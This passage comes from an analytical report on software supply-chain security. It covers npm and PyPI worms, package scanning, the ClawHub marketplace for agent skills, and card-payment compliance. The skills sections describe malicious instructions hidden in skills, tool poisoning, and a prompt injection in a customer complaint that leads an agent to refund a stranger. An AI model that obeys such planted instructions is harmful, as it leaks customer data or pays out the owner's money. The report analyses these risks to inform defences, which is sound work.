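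A build service can also attach a provenance record, a signed statement of which source code went into the package and which system built it. Anyone can use it to confirm that nobody swapped the package afterwards. In 2025, 17% of PyPI uploads came with a signed record of this general kind. But if attackers change the source code first, the record will accurately describe a malicious package. In one attack in August 2026, they took over a maintainer's GitHub account, made a commit (a recorded change to the code) and let the project's own build system publish the result. Likhith (2026) writes in *ChainDrop npm Worm* that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized".

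Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own private keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a sceptic who replies that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. The sceptic thinks Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish updates and users get them after a delay. A key that never leaves the author's computer would prevent a compromised build system from signing packages, but the author would have to sign every release by hand.

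### Finding malicious code and known flaws

GitHub scans every npm package version for malware and says hundreds of new packages a day contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, because a false-alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day.

Suppose 300 of 30,000 daily submissions are malicious, and a scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It would flag 270 malicious packages and 297 harmless ones each day. At eight minutes per package, 17 full-time reviewers could check all 567 flagged packages, compared with the 900 needed to review every submission. However, the 90% is made up, and the real detection rate is unknown, as it is for app stores.

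Some malicious packages go unnoticed for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023 and drawn 40,000 downloads. In September 2026, four npm releases carried malware that researchers had already documented, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). The second case is more worrying because known malware should be the easiest kind for a scanner to detect.

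Public databases such as OSV and GitHub's Advisory Database list confirmed malicious packages, as well as packages with accidental security flaws. A typical entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*, describes a malicious package and includes instructions for anyone who installed it to replace every password and key the package could have accessed. A package that isn't listed may be safe, or it may have a problem that nobody has reported yet.

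Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's packages with these databases and alert the maintainer when one needs replacing. These alerts are useful only if someone acts on them. Zahan and Williams could measure how quickly maintainers replaced vulnerable dependencies in about 22,000 npm packages. In half of them, the average delay after a fix came out was 940 days or more.

Updating too quickly is also risky, because the newest version may be malicious. Dependabot now waits three days by default before it proposes a routine update, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). One commenter quoted by InfoQ called this the "lowest tech solution" they had seen in a long while. Another defended the delay, saying it gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on recognising a new attack method.

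### A Scorecard result for one volunteer

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates how a project is run. It has 18 automated checks, most of them based on the project's GitHub page, each scored from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to checks on more serious risks.

A hypothetical package, written by a volunteer, finds order numbers in emails. It works, has no known flaws and hasn't needed a change for six months. Six of Scorecard's checks give no result, because the project has no automated build system and doesn't release packages through GitHub, and Scorecard leaves these checks out of the average. The table shows the other 12.

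| Check | Weight | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | 7.5 | 10 | None |
| Unreadable program files | 7.5 | 10 | None |
| Update tool | 7.5 | 10 | Dependabot is on |
| Licence | 2.5 | 10 | Present |
| Code review | 7.5 | 0 | Nobody else to review changes |
| Maintenance | 7.5 | 0 | No recent activity |
| Protection of the main copy | 7.5 | 0 | Volunteer edits it directly |
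| Tests with random input | 5 | 0 | Not set up |
| Automated search for coding flaws | 5 | 0 | Not set up |
| Security policy | 5 | 0 | No instructions for reporting flaws |
| Contributors from several organisations | 2.5 | 0 | Only one contributor |
| Best-practices badge | 2.5 | 0 | Never applied |

The overall score is 250 ÷ 67.5, or 3.7 out of 10. The volunteer could raise it to 5.2 in an afternoon by writing a security policy and switching on a free code scanner. But one person can't provide independent review or come from several organisations, and there is no good reason to keep changing finished code. The project loses 2.6 points on those three checks. Full marks for protecting the main copy also require a second person to approve changes.

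The lost points reflect some real risk. A second reader catches mistakes, and a maintainer who has stopped working on a package may not fix its next flaw. In Zahan and Williams's sample, 75% of packages scored zero for code review and 87% scored zero for maintenance. Many packages can't be scored at all, because the researchers could not match 41% of 2.1 million npm packages to a GitHub project.

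### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Zahan and Williams collected scores for 146,951 npm packages that at least one other package depended on. The projects had an average of 16.4 known, unfixed vulnerabilities, including those in their dependencies, but half had one or none. They looked for a link between score and number of vulnerabilities, allowing for each project's age, size, popularity, number of dependencies and activity. They also matched packages that scored above the median with similar packages below it.

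The researchers found with both methods that packages with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities. They put the difference at 1.4 fewer for each extra point. The true size is uncertain because a coefficient in the type of model they describe normally represents a proportional change. The overall score also appears to include Scorecard's vulnerability check. If so, part of the link is automatic, since a package with fewer known vulnerabilities would score higher whatever its other practices.

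In the matched comparison, however, higher-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Larger and newer projects with high scores tended to be faster, while smaller and older ones were slower. Zahan and Williams suggest that the security practices may create extra work for small projects, which fits the volunteer's situation.

An earlier study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), found that packages with better practices had more reported vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute that result to its small sample of 2,422 packages and incomplete vulnerability data. Their own study is much larger, but it still measures known flaws and slow repairs, so it doesn't show whether a high score makes a project less likely to be taken over by an attacker.

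### Attacks that spread by themselves

A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud, the first of the recent npm worms, appeared in September 2025. It stole passwords and keys from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to infect the packages those developers maintained. Microsoft says a second version, which appeared that November, modified hundreds of packages.

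In May 2026 a related worm infected about 170 packages on npm and PyPI. It hit 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, in about six minutes (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). Hartman calls the worm the first documented npm malware with valid high-grade provenance. Outside researchers and contributors spotted the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026).

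The August 2026 attack, called ChainDrop, was larger. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports more than 1,300 versions. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gives the packages' combined installs as two billion a month. This is their normal traffic, so it is weak evidence of how many computers the worm reached.

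The attackers published an infected version of keyv, a data storage package with 154 million weekly downloads, at 09:35 UTC on 4 August. A public warning appeared on GitHub 43 minutes later. npm began removing infected packages at 10:39 and restored the safe version of keyv at about 11:15. At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in those 100 minutes, though many would have been of older, safe versions. Some other infected packages were still available that evening.

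Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, says its monitoring flagged the malicious releases within minutes, though it sells security software and so has a reason to advertise its speed. These attacks also show that registries have an advantage over app stores, because their packages are public and any security firm can scan them without permission. Several firms do so partly to attract customers. A hobbyist who reads their warnings gets third-party assurance that other people have paid for.

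The quick discoveries also support the three-day wait. Anyone who waited three days would probably have avoided the infected TanStack and keyv releases, but waiting would not have protected them from the eight packages that attackers began publishing in 2023.

### What the registries changed

After the first worm, GitHub said it would phase out old long-lived npm tokens and one-time codes, according to iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack*. More changes followed in 2026:

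- npm blocks high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code.
- Maintainers can choose staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.
- Version 12 of npm's installation program, released on 8 July, no longer lets packages run their own scripts during installation unless the user allows it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had warned developers a month earlier.
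- PyPI rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker can't add malicious files to a version people already trust. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says it knows of no attack that had used this method.

In January 2027, GitHub plans to stop tokens that skip two-factor checks from publishing packages directly, according to its *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

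ChainDrop spread through an installation script less than four weeks after npm turned such scripts off by default. It presumably reached computers whose users still had an older version of npm or had allowed the scripts. Owners who run an agent at home may be slow to update, and the safer default doesn't protect them until they do.

Staged publishing might have stopped the first infected releases in August, because control of the maintainer's GitHub account would not have been enough to approve them. But it is optional, and InfoQ notes that only the moderate changes took effect automatically, while maintainers must opt in to the strongest protections.

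In October 2026, GitHub introduced a package firewall that inspects downloads for signs of malicious activity before they reach a company's build systems or coding agents (GitHub, 2026). It is available only to customers of GitHub's enterprise cloud service, so it gives large companies an extra check that small firms on ordinary accounts don't get.

### Who pays

Registries run mainly on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026). The paper puts the cost of running them at "millions of dollars per year" and forecasts more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. If the total cost were $10 million, a million downloads would cost about $1.

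npm has a wealthy owner, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft. PyPI belongs to the non-profit Python Software Foundation and relies on donors such as Fastly, which delivers its files. Hopper reports that PyPI's safety team is one person. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or about eight per working day, and dealt with 66% of them within four hours. That is impressive, but a service used by so many companies is vulnerable if one employee falls ill. Stricter account security adds to the workload as well, because people lose their phones and keys. PyPI resolved 2,221 requests to recover accounts that year.

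A few donors provide most of the funding for package registries, and their contributions don't grow with demand. OpenSSF and the foundations behind several registries want commercial users to pay while individuals keep free access. This would be fairer than charging every publisher. Even a small annual fee led some hobbyists to close their Gmail apps, and other people's software may depend on a hobbyist's package.

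Security checks also take up maintainers' time, which doesn't appear in any registry's budget. If maintainers spent two minutes approving each of npm's 30,000 daily submissions, they would spend a total of 1,000 hours a day. Companies would pay for some of that time, but volunteers would give the rest for free, largely to protect businesses that use their code without paying. Maintainers also travel and take leave, as a commenter on the 72-hour account freeze pointed out, so rules that require a quick response are hard on a project with one volunteer.

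Some maintainers want stronger checks. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) says the community had been asking for staged publishing for years. But according to InfoQ, npm has declined for a decade to adopt author signing on the grounds that it would deter contributors. A volunteer who finds the rules too burdensome can stop maintaining the package, leaving its users with nobody to fix the next flaw.

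## Scanning and review in marketplaces for agent add-ons

Like npm, the marketplace ClawHub lets strangers publish software that runs on other people's computers. Its skills extend OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the lamp shop's owner might install at home, so ClawHub is the closest thing to a real test of automated checks on hobbyists' agents. In January 2026 ClawHub checked almost nothing. By June it was scanning every skill before listing it, but the scanners rarely agree on which skills are dangerous, and malicious ones have kept getting through.

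### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a short description and plain-language instructions. The folder can also contain scripts. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent first loads only the description. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match the description, and runs the scripts if it needs them. Once the owner approves the skill, it can read and write files, download code and go online without further approval.

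*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44.1% of the ClawHub skills collected in early 2026 included a script. The rest were mostly text, although the text can include instructions for the agent to run commands.

A malware scanner looks for known malicious files or dangerous operations in code, so it is much less able to detect harmful instructions written in plain language. Suppose the lamp shop installs a skill for answering complaints, and one line instructs the agent to email a copy of each complaint to a "quality team" at a given address. That line could be a useful feature or a way to steal customers' data, depending on whether the address belongs to the company that runs the shop's help desk or to a thief.

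Harmless skills, like malicious ones, tell an agent what role to play and how to respond. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *MalSkillBench* that a scanner has to judge whether each instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose. Attacks written as instructions are also less reliable than attacks written as code, because the model may ignore them. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests on a real agent, 75.8% of the instruction attacks worked, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks.

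### Open publishing and the first scans

At the start of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. In early February the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on the site and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, whose skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and Gmail integrations. They included instructions to install an extra program, which stole users' passwords. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

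VPNCentral gives a higher count of 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. That is an average of almost 100 per account, so limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign, even if no one had reviewed the files.

OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, scan every skill. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no verdict on the skill, ClawHub uploads all of it, and an AI model reads the instructions and scripts and reports what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans every day. OpenClaw acknowledged in the announcement that "a clean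 scan doesn't mean a skill is safe."

In June Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Unit 42 says all five had passed existing detection tools, although it also reports that ClawHub's audit had no verdict for one of them. Three delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Another posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its publisher could profit from the launch of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers' accounts.

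Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases can't be turned into a miss rate. *MalSkills* (2026) reports broader evidence from running a detection tool of the same name on 37,858 ClawHub listings. Manual review of the results confirmed 230 malicious skills that nobody had previously disclosed. ClawHub was already using VirusTotal and its own scanner.

### Scans before listing

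On 1 June OpenClaw announced that skills now had to be scanned before appearing in the catalogue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes the three scanners. One searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, such as attempts to read passwords. VirusTotal adds the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses AI to compare a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and code would do.

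An AI agent called ClawScan then weighs the three results together with the publisher's history and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It reads the files but doesn't run the skill, according to an audit page on ClawHub. Each skill also gets a card stating who published it and what it can do, which ClawHub verifies for itself.

OpenClaw published ClawScan's results for 67,453 skills. The scanner labelled 25,504 of them suspicious (38%) and 206 malicious (0.3%). The malicious share is far below the 12% that Koi found in February, probably because ClawHub had deleted the skills from the large campaigns and the catalogue had grown. The 0.3% also excludes any malicious skills that ClawScan failed to recognise.

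Attacks continued in the second half of the year. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of clones had 1.7 million downloads, though many may have been made before the malicious code was added or been repeat downloads by the same users. Apple removes apps that use a similar bait-and-switch from its store.

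In late November the security company AIR Security described malware disguised as "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. It counted 487 public code repositories that still carried the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). One of the skills was still available on Skills.sh, another marketplace. Zahn notes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that this skill had passed three security scans.

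### Malicious skills and careless ones

Surveys of skills give very different figures, mainly because some count any weakness and others count only deliberate attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues used pattern rules and AI to check 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the skills and put 5.2% in a high-severity group whose patterns strongly suggested malicious intent, but they say their method can't reliably separate malice from carelessness.

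A month later Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. They used similar methods to pick out 4,287 suspects, then ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed that 157 were malicious. That is 0.16% of all those collected, about a thirtieth of the share that had looked malicious in the earlier survey. The test would have missed any malicious skill that did nothing suspicious while it ran, so the true share could be higher.

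*Technical Report* (2026), a survey by the security company Snyk, found a critical security issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

| Source | Skills | Flagged as risky | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | Not separated |
| *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 13.4% (critical only) | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
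| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.4% | 400 (0.27%) |
| OpenClaw | 67,453 | 37.8% | 206 (0.31%) |

The estimated share of malicious add-ons is between 0.16% and 0.31% in the three largest samples. Different scanners flag anywhere from under 1% to more than a third of add-ons as risky.

Carelessly written skills can be dangerous too. The Hacker News cites an analysis of 3,984 skills, which found that 283 exposed passwords or keys in plain text. Other flags concern documentation. The ClawHub listing *nvidia-nemoclaw* got a warning partly because its summary didn't mention a key that its instructions required.

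Banning the publisher makes sense when a marketplace finds malware, but a volunteer who forgot to declare a key needs a message explaining how to fix the mistake. A badly written skill can still expose the addresses of the lamp shop's customers, just as a malicious one can.

Figures are scarcer for tool servers, which give agents extra tools through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found security flaws in 7.2% of these servers and "tool poisoning" (hidden instructions for the agent in a tool's description) in 5.5%. A tool server can be harder to check from outside than a skill because the server's code may run on a computer that the marketplace can't inspect.

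### How often scanners agree

OpenClaw's three scanners "barely overlap at all" in the skills they flag, although OpenClaw expected them to flag mostly the same ones. Only 468 skills, or 0.69%, were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the positive findings came from one scanner alone. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75%.

OpenClaw's explanation is that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. That is plausible, given that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. This doesn't prove that VirusTotal is the better detector, because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before classifying a skill. If the scanners do cover different risks, running several makes sense, but users need to know what each warning means.

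Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

The researchers then tested whether flagged skills were dangerous by looking at the projects they came from. A command that deletes files is normal in a disk-cleanup project, even though it looks alarming by itself. They sampled 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and used AI to compare each skill with its project. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign.

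This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it probably makes skills look safer than they are. The AI read only short extracts from each project, and the sample excluded ClawHub, where the large malware campaigns took place. An honest project can also contain a malicious skill, as in the November campaign, when attackers used a stolen login to add malware to 20 real developers' repositories.

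### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 950 malicious skills, misses 50 and flags 1,980 harmless ones, so only about a third of its flags are right. If 0.3% of the skills are malicious, which is closer to what the large surveys found, only one flag in eight is right.

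Guo and colleagues tested real scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The table applies some of their results to the same 100,000 skills, 1% of which are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with AI | 984 | 16 | 23,200 | 4% |
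| AI-Infra-Guard | 866 | 134 | 15,300 | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 216 | 784 | 99 | 69% |

Sentry's scanner catches almost all malicious skills but also flags nearly a quarter of harmless ones. VirusTotal's flags are usually right, but it misses most malicious skills. Neither would be safe to use alone, although VirusTotal is a reasonable choice for automatic blocking because it rarely blocks an honest publisher.

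Detection rates also depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. Guo and colleagues had AI write most of their malicious skills to cover many kinds of attack, and VirusTotal detected 21.6% of that set. It detected 87.9% of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, where two accounts had published 81% of the skills and most of those delivered conventional malware. The 87.9% figure is a better guide to the attacks of early 2026, while the 21.6% figure better indicates what could happen if attackers vary their methods. The 87.9% figure may also be too high, since people are more likely to have found and collected malware that scanners already recognise.

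Tests can also overstate how often a scanner flags harmless skills. On a test with 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, the MalSkills tool had a 5% false-alarm rate, and 95% of its flags were right. When its developers ran it on 150,108 real skills, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms. It produced 220, presumably because the harmless skills in the test were harder to judge than average. Still, only 400 of its 620 flags (65%) were right, and nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

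### The cost of following up

Scanning is cheap compared with checking what the scanners flag. OpenClaw says it runs the full set of scans on thousands of new skills and versions every day, using millions of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. If it ran 3,000 scans a day at 10 cents each, scanning would cost about $110,000 a year, or less than $2 for each skill in the catalogue.

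If ClawScan labelled 38% of those 3,000 submissions suspicious and a person spent eight minutes on each, about as long as Apple's reviewers have per submission, ClawHub would need around 35 full-time reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $3.5 million a year, more than 30 times the assumed cost of the scans.

ClawHub instead leaves most of these decisions to the user. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* documentation tells users to review a skill's risk level, findings, permissions and source before installing it. Signed-in users can also report unsafe listings, and ClawHub can hide a listing or act against the account, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. But users who see warnings on more than a third of skills may well learn to ignore them.

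Owners with some technical skill can run the checks themselves. By July ClawScan was available as a public tool with the same scanner settings that ClawHub uses, according to its page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. Owners can use it to check skills from outside ClawHub, but they have to supply and pay for access to some of the services it relies on.

### Other marketplaces and AI companies' directories

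Marketplaces differ a lot in how they admit and host skills. ClawHub keeps its own copy of each one. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and applies more than 50 automatic rules, but links to code that other people host. Skills.sh adds a skill when someone installs it with the site's tool and has usage reporting switched on, so the publisher doesn't have to submit anything.

Marketplaces that link to skills on GitHub face an additional risk. If a developer renames or abandons an account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and replace the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, one of them with 2,032 downloads. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies.

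AI companies also run directories of custom assistants, apps and connectors (which link an assistant to an outside service). The companies can refuse a listing, and they control the assistant that uses the listed product. But there is very little independent evidence on how well they enforce their rules.

The only outside test of such a directory appears to be a study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people have set up for particular purposes, in OpenAI's GPT Store. They identified 2,051 (0.27%) that violated policies, for example by leaking private data or producing harmful content. That share is close to the malicious share in the large surveys of skills, but the two can't be compared directly. Breaking a content policy is different from stealing passwords, and custom GPTs run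 on OpenAI's servers, so a bad one can't take over the user's computer. The study also doesn't show how many GPTs OpenAI had already rejected.

No equivalent test seems to exist for connectors or apps. A researcher could submit harmless add-ons that each break one published rule and count how many the company approves, but the company would have to consent for the test to be fair to its reviewers.

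Anthropic, which introduced the skills format, leaves much of the checking to users. Its documentation warns that skills can introduce vulnerabilities and advises people to "install only from trusted sources" and to "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". A software company could follow that advice, but a lamp seller would have trouble auditing a skill.

### Safe skills in an unsafe agent

ClawHub scans skills one at a time, as *SkillProbe* (2026) notes, but an agent uses them together, so even a perfect scan of each skill would not make the lamp shop's agent safe.

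Suppose the owner installs one skill that reads the shop's mail and another that issues refunds. Both are well written, contain nothing malicious and are correctly labelled clean. The owner then tells the agent to settle complaints under £50 without asking. If a stranger's complaint contains a prompt injection, the agent may use the first skill to read it and the second to pay the stranger. No scan of either skill would have found a fault, because the danger comes from combining them with the owner's instruction.

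Permissions make this worse, because a skill's powers depend on its agent's access. In February, The Hacker News quoted researchers at the security company HiddenLayer as saying that OpenClaw had full access to the computer unless the user switched on its sandbox, which confines the agent's tools. According to Unit 42, a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

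A marketplace can't test every combination of skills. The 68,096 listings that Xiong and Zhang counted in July make about 2.3 billion possible pairs, before adding any owner's settings. An owner with ten skills has only 45 pairs, so software on the owner's computer could check them. For example, it could warn that the agent can both read messages from strangers and send money. It could then suggest a lower refund limit or a rule that the owner must approve each payment. The software would need access to the agent's permissions and the owner's instructions, which the owner doesn't send to ClawHub when installing a skill.

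## Card payment security rules for small merchants

Any shop that accepts cards has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), even if it has only one employee. The card industry reaches millions of small shops through contracts with their banks, and lets nearly all of them assess themselves. A shop can avoid most of the compliance work by having a provider whose security has been checked handle card numbers, which is known as scope reduction. Small deployers of AI agents could use the same method, but we have little good evidence on how well shops follow the rest of the standard.

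### From card network to shop

Five card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, launched PCI DSS in December 2004 to replace their separate rules. In 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard but doesn't enforce it.

Card networks have no direct contract with merchants. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes how the networks apply their rules to merchants in the UK. A network licenses acquirers, the banks and other firms that process card payments for merchants. An acquirer has to follow the network's rules and ensure that its merchants do too. If it fails, the network can impose charges on it, restrict its business or, in the worst cases, end its licence.

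A very small shop often signs up with a payment facilitator, such as Square or SumUp, which has its own contract with an acquirer. The acquirer is then responsible for the facilitator and for every shop the facilitator serves.

Acquirers and facilitators know who their merchants are because they pay them, an advantage New York City lacks in enforcing its law on hiring tools. Shops also can't easily switch to other card networks, since Visa and Mastercard handled about 98% of UK card payments in 2018.

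### Merchant levels

The networks sort merchants by their number of transactions. The table gives the levels in Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*.

| Level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | What the merchant produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment and a report on compliance |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, which a trained assessor must validate for some set-ups |
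| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | All other merchants | Self-assessment questionnaire, but no proof owed to Mastercard |

An outside assessor approved by the Council can sign the report for a Level 1 merchant. Mastercard also accepts a signature from a certified member of the merchant's staff or, where the law allows, a merchant executive. Even the largest merchants can therefore meet the rule without third-party assurance.

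Merchants normally also need an outside vulnerability scan every quarter, according to BSI, a certification company. A vendor approved by the Council uses software to check the merchant's internet-facing systems for weaknesses. Whether a small shop needs the scan depends on how it takes payments.

The lamp shop would be at Level 4. It has to comply with the standard, but its acquirer largely determines whether it has to prove this. Visa set a stricter rule for the US and Canada. Since January 2017, acquirers there have had to ensure that Level 4 merchants validate their compliance every year or qualify for an exemption. However, Visa's *Small Merchant Security Program Requirements* says the company "will not proactively enforce" the rule for individual merchants. Visa may charge the acquirer if a breach is later linked to a merchant's non-compliance.

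The levels concentrate effort on the few merchants that handle most of the money. In the UK in 2018, merchants with more than £50 million in annual card sales made up 0.1% of all merchants but took 76% of card sales by value. The 93.7% of merchants with less than £380,000 each took 6.5%.

Agent deployers would be harder to sort this way. A shop's transaction count, which acquirers already track, roughly indicates how many card numbers it could lose. The harm an agent can do depends more on its permissions, and nobody counts those.

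### Reducing what the shop has to prove

The questionnaire for merchants has nine versions, and the right one depends on how the shop takes payments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025) gives the number of requirements for online shops under version 4.0.1 of the standard.

| How the online shop takes cards | Requirements |
|---|---|
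| It stores card numbers or receives them on its own systems | All |
| Its website creates the payment form, but the numbers go straight from the customer's browser to a provider | 139 |
| Its page sends customers to a provider's payment page, or embeds that page | 27 |
| A provider hosts and manages the whole page, and the shop has no access to it | 14 |

The Council's guide doesn't specify how many requirements "all" covers. Moynagh and Pierce (2025), in *Risk-Directed Security*, count more than 500 in version 4.0, though their counting method may differ from the Council's. Both are executives at VikingCloud, which sells compliance services.

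If the lamp shop keeps customers' card numbers in a file so that regular customers don't have to retype them, it has to meet the whole standard. If it deletes the file and has its payment form send the numbers directly to a provider, it has to meet 139 requirements. If it then replaces its own form with a link to the provider's page, 112 of those no longer apply.

A thief who breaks into the shop's systems will no longer find card numbers there, even if the owner is no better at security than before.

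To use the shortest questionnaire, the owner must confirm that the shop stores no card data electronically, that the provider complies with PCI DSS, and that every part of the payment page comes directly from a compliant provider. The owner must also confirm that the shop's site is not susceptible to attacks from malicious scripts. This is difficult to judge without security expertise, and many owners probably rely on whoever built their website.

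That last condition exists because scope reduction leaves some risk with the shop. A thief who alters the shop's website could send customers to a fake payment page and collect their card numbers. The Council added outside scans to the short questionnaire because attacks on such shops had become common.

The provider needs a stricter check because so many shops depend on it. Mastercard requires an annual outside assessment of every payment gateway, and of payment facilitators with more than 300,000 transactions a year. It also publishes a monthly updated list of the providers that have passed, according to its *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Smaller facilitators assess themselves, so a shop that hands its card numbers to one may be relying on another small company's questionnaire.

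### What compliance costs a small shop

Stripe's *PCI compliance cost* estimates that a small business typically spends $1,000 to $10,000 a year on the questionnaire, scans and keeping its systems up to date. Stripe sells payment services that reduce this work, so it has an incentive to give a high estimate.

The largest payment facilitators instead include compliance, or help with it, in their overall charge to merchants. In 2021 SumUp charged 2.5% on most online sales. A shop with £20,000 of these sales would have paid £500 for payment processing and compliance help combined, and a shop that sold nothing would have paid no transaction fees. By contrast, Google's assessment fee for Gmail apps applies even to apps that earn nothing.

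Visa found another way to check fewer people, which was to focus on the outside firms that install and service small merchants' payment systems. It said that 80% of small-merchant breaches were associated with firms that had done this work insecurely. A common fault was a remote-access login that was shared or had a default password. From January 2017, acquirers in the US and Canada had to ensure that small merchants using such firms chose certified ones. Training cost $197.50 per person at an introductory half-price rate.

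One installer can serve many shops, so certifying installers is much cheaper than examining every shop. Certification could also work for freelancers and firms that set up agents for small businesses, but it would miss owners who install OpenClaw themselves.

### How many small merchants comply

No reliable compliance rate exists for the smallest merchants. Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) reported that 95% of 476 Level 1 merchants had validated their compliance by June 2015. For the roughly 5 million merchants in Level 4, the smallest category, it described compliance only as "moderate", and lower among merchants with more complex payment software.

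Many of the other figures come from surveys by ControlScan, which sells security services, and its partners. In 2009, 86% of 220 small merchants said they were somewhat or very familiar with PCI DSS, according to ControlScan's *Research Finds PCI DSS Awareness High Among Small Merchants* (2009). But the survey also found that the requirements frustrated and bewildered small merchants.

The most recent of these surveys covered 68 people who work in payments. Only 26% said that more than 60% of their merchants complied, down from 42% in 2018, according to Digital Transactions' *Keeping Merchants PCI-Compliant Is Becoming Tougher, Survey Finds* (2020). Half of respondents attributed the drop partly to merchants who had complied at first but then let their annual validation lapse. The sample is small, and the figures are at least six years old.

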